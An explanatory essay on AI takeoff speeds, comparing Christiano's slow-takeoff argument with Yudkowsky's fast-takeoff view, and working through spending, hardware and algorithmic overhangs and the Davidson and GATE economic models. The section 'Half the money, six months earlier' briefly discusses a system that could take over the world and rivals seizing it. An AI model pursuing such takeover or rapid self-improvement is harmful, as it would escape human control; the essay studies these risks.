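# Massive compute investment before human-level AI as a prediction of slow takeoff

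## What takeoff, compute and overhang mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) may become valuable gradually, with each generation of systems earning somewhat more than the last. If it does, companies and investors have a reason to spend heavily on it long before any system matches human ability, so enormous spending should come before human-level AI. The question is whether that reasoning holds, and what we could conclude about how AI would develop from there if the spending did come first.

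People have long argued about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from useful to far beyond human ability, with the economic change that follows. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and those who agree with him expect a slow takeoff, in which AI changes the economy and attracts investment on a very large scale before it reaches human level. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and those who agree with him expect a fast takeoff, a sharp jump that could come whether or not much was spent on AI beforehand. The two sides disagree about the odds, and neither claims certainty. Christiano gave fast takeoff about a one in three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

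Human-level AI, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), can do virtually all the cognitive work that people do. *Takeoff speeds report* (Davidson, 2023) includes in this work the thinking part of manual jobs, such as deciding how to make a plumbing repair. Transformative AI brings change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, for instance by raising the rate of economic growth about tenfold.

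### Why "slow" is still very fast

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) proposed a test based on world output, the total value of what the world produces in a year. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. The four years must end before the one-year doubling starts, because otherwise that doubling could itself make output double over the four years. Takeoff is fast if the jump to transformative AI comes without a comparable period of large impact before it.

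A four-year doubling of world output would be much faster than any in modern economic history. The International Monetary Fund put world growth at 3.5 percent in 2025, and in October 2026 it forecast 3.1 percent for 2026 and 3.4 percent for 2027, according to *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (The Korea Times, 2026). At those rates, output doubles in 20 to 23 years. Doubling in four years would require growth of about 19 percent a year, roughly six times the current pace. In Davidson's historical series, which starts at 5000 BC, the fastest doubling took 15 years and ended in 1977.

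The test's ratio between one doubling time and the next is based on history. The research group AI Impacts checked how often the world economy had doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. Its *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) lists two apparent cases, both before 3000 BC, and the earlier one is less certain because its records are fairly sparse. A fast takeoff would therefore be a sharper acceleration than any since the spread of farming.

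*A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, illustrates takeoff speeds with an example. Suppose AI can substitute perfectly for human workers, so that world output is human output plus AI output. If AI output triples every year and human output stays at 100, world output follows this path.

| Year | AI output | World output | Growth in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
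| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2.4% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7.1% |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Output almost doubles between year 0 and year 4, and normal growth in human output supplies the small remainder. The one-year doubling comes in year 5. This path counts as slow, yet in year 1, four years before the one-year doubling, the economy is growing at an ordinary 2.4 percent.

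If AI output in this example grew fourfold a year instead, the first one-year doubling of world output would begin when AI output was only half of human output. World output would then be 150, well short of double its level four years earlier, even allowing for growth in human output. The takeoff would count as fast, even though the curve would be just as smooth. So the test measures the length of the intermediate stage rather than the smoothness of progress, where the intermediate stage is the period when AI is already a large part of the economy but does not yet dominate it.

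The philosopher Nick Bostrom used an older scale in his book *Superintelligence*. He called a takeoff "slow" if it lasts decades or centuries, "moderate" if it lasts months or years, and "fast" if it lasts minutes to days. Much of what Christiano calls slow is moderate on Bostrom's scale.

World output is also an imperfect measure of takeoff speed. Davidson distinguishes how fast AI capabilities improve from how fast they affect the world, and notes that either can be faster. Regulation could keep very capable systems out of most workplaces for years, delaying their effect on output. Christiano's test concerns the effect on the world, but spending on computers affects capabilities first, and affects output only if people use the systems.

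### How money becomes capability

AI developers build a modern system by training it, which means running an enormous number of calculations over data until the system performs well. Compute is the number of those calculations, and the unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single piece of arithmetic. Better methods get the same ability from fewer calculations, so researchers also track effective compute, which adjusts for the quality of the methods:

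**effective compute = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic efficiency**

Algorithmic efficiency is a multiplier relative to a base year, which Davidson sets at 2020. If today's methods could train a given system with half the FLOP that 2020 methods would have needed, the multiplier is 2.

His report contains the figures for a rough example. At the time, an Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI, rented for $1 an hour and performed about 10¹⁴ FLOP each second. A dollar therefore bought about 3.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and $100 million bought 3.6 × 10²⁵. With a multiplier of 2, the effective compute is 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

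Effective compute is the product of three parts, so their yearly growth factors multiply. Davidson supposes that spending on the largest training run grows at 30 percent a year, FLOP per dollar at 40 percent and algorithmic efficiency at 40 percent. These rates are continuously compounded, so the yearly factors are about 1.35, 1.49 and 1.49, and effective compute grows about threefold a year. At that pace, a millionfold increase takes a little under 13 years. He chose the rates to illustrate the method, not to measure the current trend.

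The three parts differ in how quickly anyone can change them. Cheaper chips and better methods take years of engineering and research. A company's board can decide within a quarter to spend ten times as much, although the company must then wait for the chips and power.

Public figures for AI spending mix training, inference and capital expenditure (capex), but only training spending belongs in the formula for a training run. Training produces a finished model. Inference is running that model for users, and the chips that do it make up the inference fleet. Capex is money spent on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power supply, which may be used for training or inference.

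If a company spends $10 billion on a data center in one year, the full amount counts as capex that year. Suppose everything in the data center lasts five years, and the company uses a tenth of the machines for three months to train a model. The run uses up about $50 million of the equipment's value, not counting power and salaries. The capex figure is 200 times that amount, so a report of record capex is, on its own, weak evidence about the size of the largest training run.

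Revenue is what customers pay, much of it for inference. AI companies often publish a run rate instead, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. If monthly sales climb evenly from $100 million in January to $1.2 billion in December, the company books $7.8 billion over the year and can announce a run rate of $14.4 billion in December. Both numbers are accurate, but the run rate better reflects current sales when a company is growing that quickly. It would match the next year's revenue only if monthly sales stayed at December's level.

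### Spending, hardware and algorithmic overhang

An overhang is a stock of resources that could quickly raise AI capability but are not yet used to do so. Writers use the word loosely. *Taboo compute overhang*, a LessWrong post, reports that the writer's friends gave different answers when asked what "hardware overhang" meant. The most common was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The post rejects this definition as useless because very little hardware would be enough with arbitrarily good methods. It suggests a more practical meaning, the extent to which developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. That definition still doesn't specify whether developers lack money, chips or ideas, and the argument about early investment depends on which they lack.

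A **spending overhang** is money not yet invested in AI that would be if its value were clear. Suppose the largest training run costs $100 million, and investors would pay $10 billion for one if convinced of the return. The overhang is a factor of 100. At the threefold yearly growth in Davidson's example, ordinary progress would take about four years to increase effective compute by the same factor.

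A **hardware overhang** is a stock of installed chips that could train a much larger model or run very many copies of one. The company with the $10 billion data center used a tenth of its machines for three months. Using all of them for a year would make the training run 40 times larger, with no new construction. The number of copies can increase by far more, because training a model takes much more compute than running it. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, also on Astral Codex Ten, quotes Davidson's calculation for a developer that trains a human-level system with 10³² FLOP, counted in 2020 terms, over four months. That takes hardware that performs about 10²⁵ FLOP per second. If one copy needs 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, a tenth of the same hardware can run 100 million copies as soon as training ends.

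AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* also describes the opposite case, in which the software for powerful AI arrives before the hardware to run it has become cheap. The first such system is then very expensive, and such systems stay rare for a while.

An **algorithmic overhang** consists of better methods, known or easily found, that developers have not yet applied at full scale. Industrial planning software provides a real example. A 2010 report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, cited in *Computing overhang*, another LessWrong page, found that computers solved a benchmark production-planning problem 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000, or about a doubling every year. But a firm that kept buying new computers while still using its 1988 software could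 have gained the whole 43,000-fold speedup on the day it switched to the new software.

An overhang matters for takeoff because a developer who exploits it can advance much faster than steady growth would allow. In one of Davidson's examples, human-level AI needs a million times more effective compute than some weaker system. With steady growth, closing that gap takes almost 13 years, and the world sees many intermediate systems along the way. But if there were a hundredfold spending overhang and a hundredfold algorithmic overhang, a developer who exploited both at once would gain a factor of 10,000 in the time it takes to raise the money and build the machines. The remaining factor of 100 would take about four years. With a large enough overhang, almost no intermediate systems would appear, and few people would have time to build businesses on them.

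Early spending uses up the spending overhang. If investors raise spending on the largest training run from $100 million to $8 billion over several years, the 80-fold increase comes in steps while the systems are weak. Someone who later proved the value of AI beyond doubt and drew in the full $10 billion would increase spending by a factor of only 1.25. Early spending does not automatically shrink the algorithmic overhang, since buying chips does not by itself uncover a better method. The chips also remain in data centers after each training run ends, available for a larger run or for running many more copies of the next system.

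## The slow-takeoff argument: money arrives before the transformation

Christiano's case for a slow takeoff is largely a claim about investors. If each improvement in AI earns money, investors will fund the next one, until an extra dollar returns no more than a dollar. A developer who arrives late with a large budget will then find that others have already made most of the cheap improvements. Parts of the case predate his February 2018 essay. The economist Robin Hanson defended gradual progress against Yudkowsky in 2008, and as *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts, Christiano took up some of Hanson's arguments and added new ones.

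Three years after the essay, Christiano defended it in a written exchange with Yudkowsky on 14 and 15 September, published as Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). Yudkowsky first responded to the essay section by section, and the two then questioned each other for about two hours.

### Why a weaker system comes first

A slightly worse version of a machine is easier to build than the machine itself, so somebody usually builds it first. Christiano likewise thought that someone would probably build a slightly less intelligent AI before an extremely intelligent one, and that the less intelligent one would already raise economic growth and military power almost as much.

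A system can be worse because it makes more mistakes or because it does the same work slowly and at great expense. Christiano used this distinction to consider whether AI might suddenly acquire general ability, the capacity to learn and reason about almost anything. He argued that if general ability is very useful, designers will accept slower, more expensive systems to get it as early as they can. It would therefore first appear in systems that were weak in other respects.

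Human evolution looks like a counterexample. Chimpanzees have most of the brain that humans have but almost none of the effect on the world. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers try to make every system useful. A quality that nobody is trying to improve can jump when something else changes, but he expected the usefulness of AI to rise more evenly. Yudkowsky thought this missed the lesson, which he took to be that a small change in design can bring a very large gain in ability.

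If Christiano is right that a weaker system will come first, investment follows. A nearly transformative system earns a great deal, and its earnings show everyone else what a better one would be worth. In the essay, he predicted that people would see human-level AI coming and invest heavily. As they do, they use up the easy improvements. Christiano expected individual AI projects to make sudden gains all the time, for instance when a team learns a training trick it had been missing. But he did not expect this of the leading projects, because their teams would already have found the easy tricks.

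### Half the money, six months earlier

Christiano used his argument about the timing of investment to answer the worry that, because of a hardware overhang, the world might go from having no powerful systems to having millions of copies as soon as one developer finishes training. He replied that before anyone can train a really powerful system, someone else can train a slightly worse one.

He argued that if a developer can raise $X to train a system that could take over the world, someone would almost certainly have wanted to raise $X/2 six months earlier for a system that could merely transform it. The owner of the earlier system would have had six months of enormous profits. He made the same argument about military power. A rival could have spent less earlier, gained a large military advantage, and used it to seize whatever the later developer was building.

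The same reasoning applies to the developer who raised $X/2, and to the one before that. The table starts from a decisive training run that costs $100 billion and halves the cost for each six months before that. The last column gives the profit, after the cost of running the system, that would repay each run before the next one replaces it.

| Time before the decisive run | Cost of the largest run | Profit that repays it in six months |
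|---|---|---|
| 5 years | $98 million | $195 million a year |
| 4 years | $391 million | $781 million a year |
| 3 years | $1.6 billion | $3.1 billion a year |
| 2 years | $6.3 billion | $12.5 billion a year |
| 1 year | $25 billion | $50 billion a year |
| 6 months | $50 billion | $100 billion a year |
| 0 | $100 billion | |

The developer at the bottom of the table spends twice the previous record. If the previous record had been $98 million, the same spending would have been a thousand times the record.

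The comparison between the $50 billion and $100 billion runs depends on how ability responds to resources. At the growth rates in Davidson's example, cheaper chips and better methods raise effective compute per dollar by about 49 percent in six months, so the $50 billion run has roughly a third of the effective compute of the $100 billion run. Christiano has to assume that the smaller system can do a large share of what the decisive system can do. If general ability appears only above some threshold between the two, the $50 billion system may be worth very little.

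In the two years before the decisive run, the harder requirement is finding customers. To recover the cost of a $25 billion run in six months, a developer needs to be earning profits at a rate of $50 billion a year within months of finishing it. Buyers must be able to put the system to work quickly, and competition must not push prices so low that buyers keep nearly all the benefit. This is easier if the developer can reuse its data center for the next run, since it then doesn't have to recover the full cost in six months.

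In the earlier years, when the largest run costs $98 million or $391 million, the resulting system may earn little. The argument then depends on investors paying for a weak system because they expect its successors to earn a return. Spending on the largest run also quadruples every year throughout the five years, so developers have to find the chips, power and staff to match. Christiano's reasoning shows that such spending would be profitable, but not that suppliers could keep up.

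The cost need not fall by half every six months. If it halved every year instead, the same path from $98 million to $100 billion would take ten years. The argument also holds if investors miss a single step. If nobody had paid for the $50 billion system, the decisive developer would have gone from $25 billion to $100 billion, a factor of four instead of two. Seven missed steps in a row would leave a factor of 256. The spending overhang is therefore small unless investors have ignored or misjudged AI for several steps in a row.

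Christiano said in Yudkowsky and Christiano that he would not be surprised if research produced something worth ten times what was spent on it, in a case picked out because it succeeded. In the comments below the transcript, he called it crazy for someone to spend $1 billion and then take in $100 billion a year. A return that large would mean that many people had passed up very profitable investments for a long time.

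### AlphaGo and neglected fields

AlphaGo, built by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Yudkowsky regards it as a sharp break from the earlier trend in computer Go, and so as a warning about AI in general. Christiano thought it showed what happens when a large laboratory enters a field that has had little funding. Until then an individual programmer could write the best Go program, whereas DeepMind had a team and Google's computers.

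He proposed judging progress in Go against research spending as well as time, and expected the curve would then look ordinary. He said he did not know in much detail what had happened in board games, and that his claim was closer to a prediction than to an explanation after the fact.

The same spending can improve a program much more in a neglected field. Suppose a program's strength rises by the same amount each time cumulative spending on the problem doubles. If a laboratory puts $100 million into a field that has received $5 million, it multiplies the total by 21, which is more than four doublings. In a field that has already received $100 billion, the laboratory would need to spend $2 trillion to get the same gain. Christiano did not commit to a particular formula, but he thought most reasonable ones would give roughly the right answer for Go.

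He thinks a field can be safe from this kind of jump without trillions in investment. Once companies are investing hundreds of billions, he said, it is hard for any of them to pull ahead, though it could still happen.

In the debate, Christiano called the jump in Go a few years of progress. About a week later he worked through the ratings and at first put AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, five or six years ahead of the earlier trend. After correcting his calculation he settled on about ten years, and conceded that this was a lot more than five. His explanation of the jump could still be right, because a neglected field may well have ten years of easy progress available. But the larger the jump in Go, the more his forecast for AI depends on there being no important neglected area.

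Christiano expected every relevant technology to attract money, and he imagined investment so heavy that the main limit would be the supply of skilled workers. Yudkowsky objected that inventors often succeed outside a field's well-funded efforts, as the Wright brothers did. Christiano found this unlikely for AI. He said a technique that helps with general problem solving should also help with existing uses of machine learning, because "it's all the same stuff".

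He acknowledged one large historical exception to gradual progress, nuclear weapons, the first of which were far more destructive than anything before them. He saw signs of his pattern even there, since the United States spent years and, by his estimate, tens of billions of dollars on the bomb, at a time when the country accounted for about 35 percent of the world's spending on munitions.

### What Christiano predicted in 2018 and 2021

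The 2018 essay set out the test based on world output and a general expectation that people would invest heavily. In 2021, Yudkowsky asked what it would mean for things to "get crazy" in the years before the most extreme changes, and Christiano gave a more specific answer, mainly about spending.

| | His estimate for 2021 | What he expected before the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Research on AI | about $10 billion a year | trillions, with hardware research and new computing clusters |
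| Research on hardware | about $100 billion a year | included in the trillions |
| One firm like Google, on automating AI research | no figure | hundreds of billions |
| Google's share of the US economy | about 1 percent | 10 to 20 percent, together with its peers |
| Revenue from AI | no figure | probably trillions |

He also expected chip making to scale up massively, with buyers bidding up the prices of its inputs. He did not expect heavy industry to grow too. Steel production would probably stay level and might even fall, because manufacturers would put their new capacity into computers.

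The money would come largely from investors hoping for later profits. Rising share prices would let AI companies raise a significant fraction of world output for research, hardware and data centers. He thought that redirecting the research budgets of existing technology companies could alone bring AI spending to a few hundred billion dollars a year. Accounting problems and a shortage of well-informed investors would keep the total from going higher.

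These were rough numbers from a late-night conversation. Earlier in it, he had estimated current spending on the relevant technologies at perhaps $1 billion a year, a tenth of his later estimate for AI research. It is also unclear whether "trillions" meant a yearly rate or a total. He used the word alongside two yearly rates, which suggests trillions a year, but moments later he spoke of an industry that had invested trillions in total. By his estimates, $1 trillion a year would be about nine times the combined spending on AI and hardware research, and a hundred times the spending on AI research alone.

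Christiano did not say what year this stage would come. He did say that his view would have been wrong if the most extreme changes, such as a Dyson sphere (an imagined structure around the sun that captures its energy), came as early as 2025. He thought the world economy would very likely grow by 10 percent in a single year before any catastrophe from AI.

He made a smaller forecast about Codex, a programming assistant that OpenAI had recently released and that he did not yet consider useful. He guessed that its value would quickly reach some level below $10 million a year and then double every year, which would put it at no more than $320 million a year after five years.

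Christiano also said his view would move toward Yudkowsky's if people jumped from $100 billion of research "ever" to $1 trillion in a single year. The comparison is between one year's spending and all the spending before it, so the size of the yearly total is not enough to settle the question.

Spending that grew at a steady rate would have to increase elevenfold every year for one year's total to be ten times everything spent before it. When spending doubles every year, each year's total roughly equals everything spent before it, and when it quadruples, as in the table of training runs, each year's total is about three times everything before it. The condition can only refer to AI research, because he estimated that hardware research was already using $100 billion a year. He did not say how far his opinion would move, and spending that reached the same $1 trillion by doubling for six or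 seven years would not meet the condition.

### What has to hold for the money to come early

The argument requires investors to see the returns coming. Christiano thought they would, because in his experience AI models improve continuously as developers make them larger, and the first demonstration is almost useless. He expected developers to build the first version of an important system somewhat before it was a big deal, which would give people a chance to notice. Yudkowsky thought a much weaker version might earn nothing and attract nobody, and that the result that persuades a company to invest could come from the powerful system itself.

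The argument also requires capital to move quickly to wherever the profits are, and Christiano gave an example that counts against this. He said Nvidia was selling its chips at about ten times their cost. He expected competitors to erode the markup, and he expected Nvidia's shares to fall relative to those of other companies that stood to gain from AI. But he admitted that he had been wrong to think Google would compete more aggressively for this market. He had also moved most of his own Nvidia money into other semiconductor companies over the previous year, and those shares had risen 50 percent while Nvidia's rose 70 percent. One year of share prices is weak evidence, but Google's hesitation is more significant because Google had its own AI chips and could see Nvidia's profits.

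Finally, developers have to be able to sell systems that fall short of human-level AI. In the essay, Christiano reasoned that current AI takes a long time to deploy after it is built and very powerful AI would take little, so he expected systems in between to take an intermediate time. Yudkowsky's main objection was that regulation and bureaucracy would keep AI out of most of the economy until it was powerful enough to get around them. Christiano answered by listing industries he thought had room to grow: factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment, power lines and the contents of data centers. He said some governments might refuse to let companies build these things, but probably not all of them would.

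AI companies can also use their own systems to speed up AI research, without waiting for outside customers. Christiano expected this to begin gradually. Once people and AI together were making progress twice as fast as people alone, the next doubling of speed might take another six months, and the one after that three months. But he thought a sudden takeoff was very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or were unable to, for reasons unrelated to the systems' abilities, and then one day became willing.

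## Economic models in which investment responds to better AI

Christiano argued that investors would respond to each improvement in AI, but he did not calculate how quickly their money would produce the next one. Tom Davidson calculated this in his 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a funder of research on AI risk. In 2025 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, published a second model. Davidson makes an assumption about how fast spending grows, while Epoch AI calculates the optimal amount to spend.

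### Davidson's loop

The loop begins with the largest training run, where more effective compute produces a system that can do more of the cognitive tasks people do for pay. Davidson's best guess is that, with 2020 methods, it would take 10³² FLOP to train a system that can do 20 percent of those tasks, weighted by economic value, and 10³⁶ FLOP to train one that can do all of them. He calls the ratio between the two the effective FLOP gap, which here is 10,000.

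When AI takes over a task, people move to the remaining ones and output rises. If AI automates a share x of all tasks, output grows by a factor of at least 1/(1−x) and, on Davidson's guess about bottlenecks, at most 1/(1−x)³. If it automates 20 percent of tasks, output grows by a factor of between 1.25 and 1.95. Automation raises research output in the same way, so chips and algorithms improve faster. A richer economy also spends more on AI, which makes the next training run larger.

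Investors enter Davidson's model at a single moment, when they "wake up" to what AI is worth. He sets this at the point when AI can automate 6 percent of tasks, although one of his footnotes gives 3 percent.

| | Before wake-up | After wake-up | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware research | grows 4% a year | grows 17% a year | 1% of world output |
| People working on software research | grows 20% a year | grows 25% a year | a share of world output |
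| Spending on the largest training run | recent pace | grows about 2.6-fold a year, later doubles every 3 years | 1% of world output |

Spending on the largest training run grows because the world spends more on AI chips and because the run uses a rising share of them, up to about 10 percent. Davidson guesses that world spending on AI chips doubles every three years, based on the growth of the chip industry, the time needed to build a chip factory and the expansion of munitions production in wartime. He says the largest run's share triples each year, but the continuous growth rate he gives, 72 percent a year, implies that it only doubles, and his totals fit doubling. His simulations usually reach human-level AI before a single run costs 1 percent of world output, which would be about $1 trillion.

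AI companies' profits do not appear in these rules. Davidson says that either revenue or impressive demonstrations could attract the investment, but he models neither and calls his assumptions about investment "hacky". Because he puts wake-up at 6 percent of tasks and starts measuring takeoff at 20 percent, his assumptions guarantee that spending speeds up before takeoff. His model can therefore be used to estimate how fast things would move if investors noticed AI's value in time, but not whether they will notice.

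With human investment alone, and some bottlenecks included, going from 20 to 100 percent of tasks takes about 12 years. Adding the work that AI does in research and the wider economy cuts this to about 5 years. Davidson then ran 10,000 simulations with varying assumptions. The median was 2.9 years, a tenth of the runs took under 0.8 years, and a tenth took over 12.5. His own estimate, which allows for what the model omits, has a median of 3 years and a wider range, from 0.3 to 20 years.

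Christiano's test for a slow takeoff requires world output to double over a complete four-year period before the first one-year doubling begins. In Davidson's median results, output is doubling every 8.4 years when full automation is five years away, every 2.4 years when it is two years away, and every 0.7 years when it is one year away. Interpolating between these rates, output grows by roughly 80 to 95 percent in the four years before the first one-year doubling begins, just short of the required doubling. The calculation is rough, because Davidson took the median for each date separately, and he thinks the growth rates are too high because he left out delays in deploying AI. Still, a model with smooth progress and eager investors ends up close to the border between slow and fast takeoff.

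### A version to run by hand

Davidson also gives a simpler calculation that ignores AI's help with research. Better chips, better algorithms and rising world spending on chips together increase effective compute by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, a factor of about 2.5. As long as the largest training run is also taking a growing share of the world's AI chips, the increase is 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, a factor of 5.

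Suppose two worlds have the same chips and algorithms, and each spends $100 billion a year on AI chips. In the first, developers already use 10 percent of the chips for the largest training run, at a cost of about $10 billion. In the second, they use 0.1 percent, or $100 million. The first world can already train a system that does 20 percent of tasks. The second has a hundredth of the compute for its largest run, so if that compute grows by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, it reaches the same point five years later. Its investors then respond by raising the share of chips in the largest run, either at Davidson's pace or to 10 percent within a year.

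| | Early spending | Late spending, gradual | Late spending, within one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of chips in the largest run when AI can do 20% of tasks | 10% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Year in which AI can do 20% of tasks | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Year in which AI can do 100% of tasks | 10 | 10.7 | 10 |
| Length of the passage | 10 years | 5.7 years | 5 years |
| Length if the gap is a factor of 100 instead of 10,000 | 5 years | 2.9 years | 10 months |

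Full automation arrives at nearly the same time in all three cases. Early spending mainly makes partly capable systems arrive sooner, so people live with them for longer. The late spenders go through the same stages in about half the time, and if the gap between partly capable systems and full automation is small, they can close it with a single year of heavy spending. The early spenders cannot speed up in this way because they have already reached the ceiling on their share of chips.

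This matters most if human-level AI is easy to build. The largest training run would then use only a small share of the world's chips when takeoff began, and developers could close most of a small gap just by using more of them. When Davidson lowered his median training requirement from about 10³⁶ to about 10³¹ FLOP, the median takeoff fell to 1.7 years.

The quick scale-up depends on the chips already existing, so that a late spender can take them over from other companies. If the chips still had to be made, and world spending on them doubled every three years, a hundredfold increase would take about 20 years.

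AI's own contribution to research makes early spending matter less. Suppose it raises the 0.4 to an average of 1.0, in line with the 2.5-fold speed-up in Davidson's simulations, and the chip share grows as before. The passage then takes 4 years for the early spenders and 3.1 for the gradual late spenders, so a difference of more than four years shrinks to less than one. Davidson's ranking of the parameters that matter most for takeoff speed also supports this. The training requirement and the size of the gap come first, followed by how much research slows when more researchers work in parallel, and none of the top seven is a growth rate of spending.

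### How GATE chooses investment

*GATE* (2025), whose name stands for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, has no wake-up rule. Epoch AI's model has an imaginary planner who runs the world economy for the benefit of a typical household. At every moment the planner divides world output between consumption and four kinds of investment: computing hardware, research on hardware, research on algorithms, and ordinary capital such as buildings and machines. The planner also decides how much compute goes to training and how much to running finished systems. The aim is to maximize this sum over all future time:

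**∫ e^(−(β−g)t) × (c^(1−η) − 1)/(1−η) dt**

Here c is consumption per person, β is the rate at which the planner discounts the future (5 percent a year by default), g is population growth, and η, set at 1.45, determines how much less an extra dollar is worth to a richer person. The planner invests until the consumption given up today is worth as much as the consumption gained later.

Two costs slow the planner down. It loses about 30 percent of its computing hardware each year, and the cost of adding hardware rises steeply with the speed of expansion, because a chip factory takes about two years to build.

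AI can do 10 percent of tasks at the start. That share stays flat until effective compute passes a certain level, then grows with the logarithm of compute until AI can do every task at 10^36.5 FLOP. By default, the rise happens over the last 55 percent of the orders of magnitude between the largest training run at the start of 2025 and the one that automates everything. Before the rise begins, the planner has to spend heavily while getting little new automation, and does so because it knows the whole curve in advance.

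A rough calculation shows why that can be worthwhile. Workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year. If full automation would add that much to yearly output and is ten years away, extra investment that brought it forward by one year would produce a gain worth about $30 trillion today, discounted at 5 percent. If consumption per person had doubled by then, each extra dollar would be worth 37 percent of a dollar today under the formula, reducing the gain to about $11 trillion. Either figure would justify spending far more than anyone does now.

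*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that the best level of AI investment for 2025 in the GATE model's default run is $25 trillion, or 24 percent of world output. Three months earlier, Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) announcement had put it at nearly $20 trillion and called that unrealistic. The announcement also described a strong form of Christiano's prediction, in which investment in compute alone rises above 10 percent of world output, about 50 times the level at the time, before AI has produced much value.

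### Why actual spending was so much lower

The model starts from $200 billion a year of investment in compute, an estimate based on the major AI firms' spending in 2024. Potlogea and Ho also compare the optimum of $25 trillion in a single year with the $500 billion, one-fiftieth as much, that OpenAI and its partners had committed in total to Stargate, a data center program.

Part of the shortfall might come from companies capturing only a fraction of the value their research creates. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed GATE for Epoch AI, pointed out that apart from this effect, an economy with sufficiently complete markets would invest as the planner does. Potlogea and Ho tested this explanation by letting the planner perceive only a tenth of the effect of research spending, and investment in 2025 barely changed.

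Doubt among investors made more difference. In this version, the planner thinks there is an even chance that automation will stop at 30 percent of tasks. Together with the research adjustment, this lowered investment from 24 to 15 percent of world output, which is still about 80 times the $200 billion. The planner cannot resolve the doubt early because the two possible futures look identical until AI passes 30 percent. The probability of full automation then jumps from one half to one, so an investor in that position would suddenly see a much stronger case for spending, even though AI had improved smoothly.

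Potlogea and Ho offer other explanations, including regulation that might keep AI out of workplaces, taxes on unusually high profits, the unknown cost of robots for physical work, and investors' habit of expecting the future to resemble the past. They could not identify the main cause. They took the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, to be weighed against the harm AI might do.

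The causes have different implications for takeoff. If investors are only being cautious, there is a very large spending overhang, and a convincing demonstration could release it. If regulation or a shortage of factories is holding spending back, a demonstration would change little until those obstacles were gone. Such obstacles could be strong, since at Davidson's figure of one doubling every three years, world spending on chips would take 17 years to grow 50-fold. If the model is wrong about what the money would buy, the $25 trillion figure is not evidence of an overhang.

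There is good reason to doubt the model. In its default run, the world economy also grows by 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. The hosts of Empiricrafting's podcast episode on the paper, *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, were just as startled by the number. The growth and investment figures come from the same equations, so rejecting the growth figure is a reason to put less trust in the investment figure. Epoch AI itself says one likely source of error is that GATE lets software replace human workers at every task without any robots. Some of the $50 trillion in wages that motivates the planner's investment is for work that chips can't do without robots.

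### Objections to both models

Ryan Greenblatt, another of Epoch AI's reviewers, thought GATE was too conservative. He objected that its treatment of research effectively ignores AI that works faster or better than people, and that even its 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than his own median. He had spent about three hours on the paper and was unsure whether changing the settings could correct for this. Potlogea and Ho concede much of the point. GATE does not allow rapid self-improvement in software without many more chips or much faster economic growth. Davidson's model does, and he puts the chance of a temporary episode of this kind at about 65 percent. If one happens, earlier investment matters less, because the last stage needs little new hardware.

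Golub's main criticism was that GATE fixes how far human and AI work depend on each other, whereas an AI that starts as an assistant may later manage the people it assisted. He thought many of the results could change if this assumption were relaxed. He also doubted that companies underinvest, since they do not bear the risks their research creates and may overspend to get ahead in a market where the winner takes nearly everything. The GATE paper acknowledges that its planner leaves out competition between firms. Epoch AI chose the planner to avoid arbitrary assumptions about how AI markets will work, and left modeling those markets for later versions.

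Both reviewers accepted the general approach without question, but others do not. A review of Davidson's report on Astral Codex Ten raises the suspicion that forecasters with many adjustable parameters keep revising them until the result looks sensible. Davidson has 16 main parameters and 50 additional ones. According to the review, this is less of a concern for his takeoff speeds, because there was no common opinion for them to match. Potlogea and Ho see a similar danger in adding assumptions that slow growth to GATE until its growth figures look normal, since they would then be choosing the answer. They therefore leave these assumptions out by default.

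Davidson guessed that wake-up would happen around 2034. In mid-2023 the Astral Codex Ten review called that date far too conservative, though it left open whether wake-up had already happened. It suggested treating wake-up as a gradual process and the single date as a convenience for the model.

Both models also leave out sudden jumps in what AI can do. Davidson estimates about a 6 percent chance of a jump around the human level worth more than ten years of earlier progress. To allow for this, he added about 10 percentage points to the probability of a takeoff lasting less than a year. He made this adjustment by judgment, outside the simulations.

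In its documentation for GATE, Epoch AI describes the model's results as conditional forecasts and warns that the numbers are much less reliable than the general patterns. The models are best at showing which assumptions matter, such as the size of the gap between a system that can do 20 percent of tasks and one that can do them all, but they cannot show how large that gap is. Davidson looked for evidence outside his model. Comparisons of brain size and ability suggest a gap of about 2 orders of magnitude, while the improvement from OpenAI's language model GPT-2 to its successor GPT-3 suggests about 5. At 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, the smaller gap would take five years to cross and the larger more than twelve.

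## The fast-takeoff argument: a threshold that earlier spending does not reveal

Yudkowsky expects the kind of sudden jump that Davidson's simulations left out, and he thinks the economy would show little sign of it beforehand.

Yudkowsky had defended a fast takeoff since his 2008 debate with Hanson. Hanson thought AI would change the world as industry did, through decades of inventions that each made the next possible. He expected the first human-like AIs to be digital copies of human brains. Yudkowsky thought that once researchers built human-like AI, more compute and the AI's own abilities would quickly make it far more capable than people. He estimated this would take between a few hours and a few years, depending on where one starts counting.

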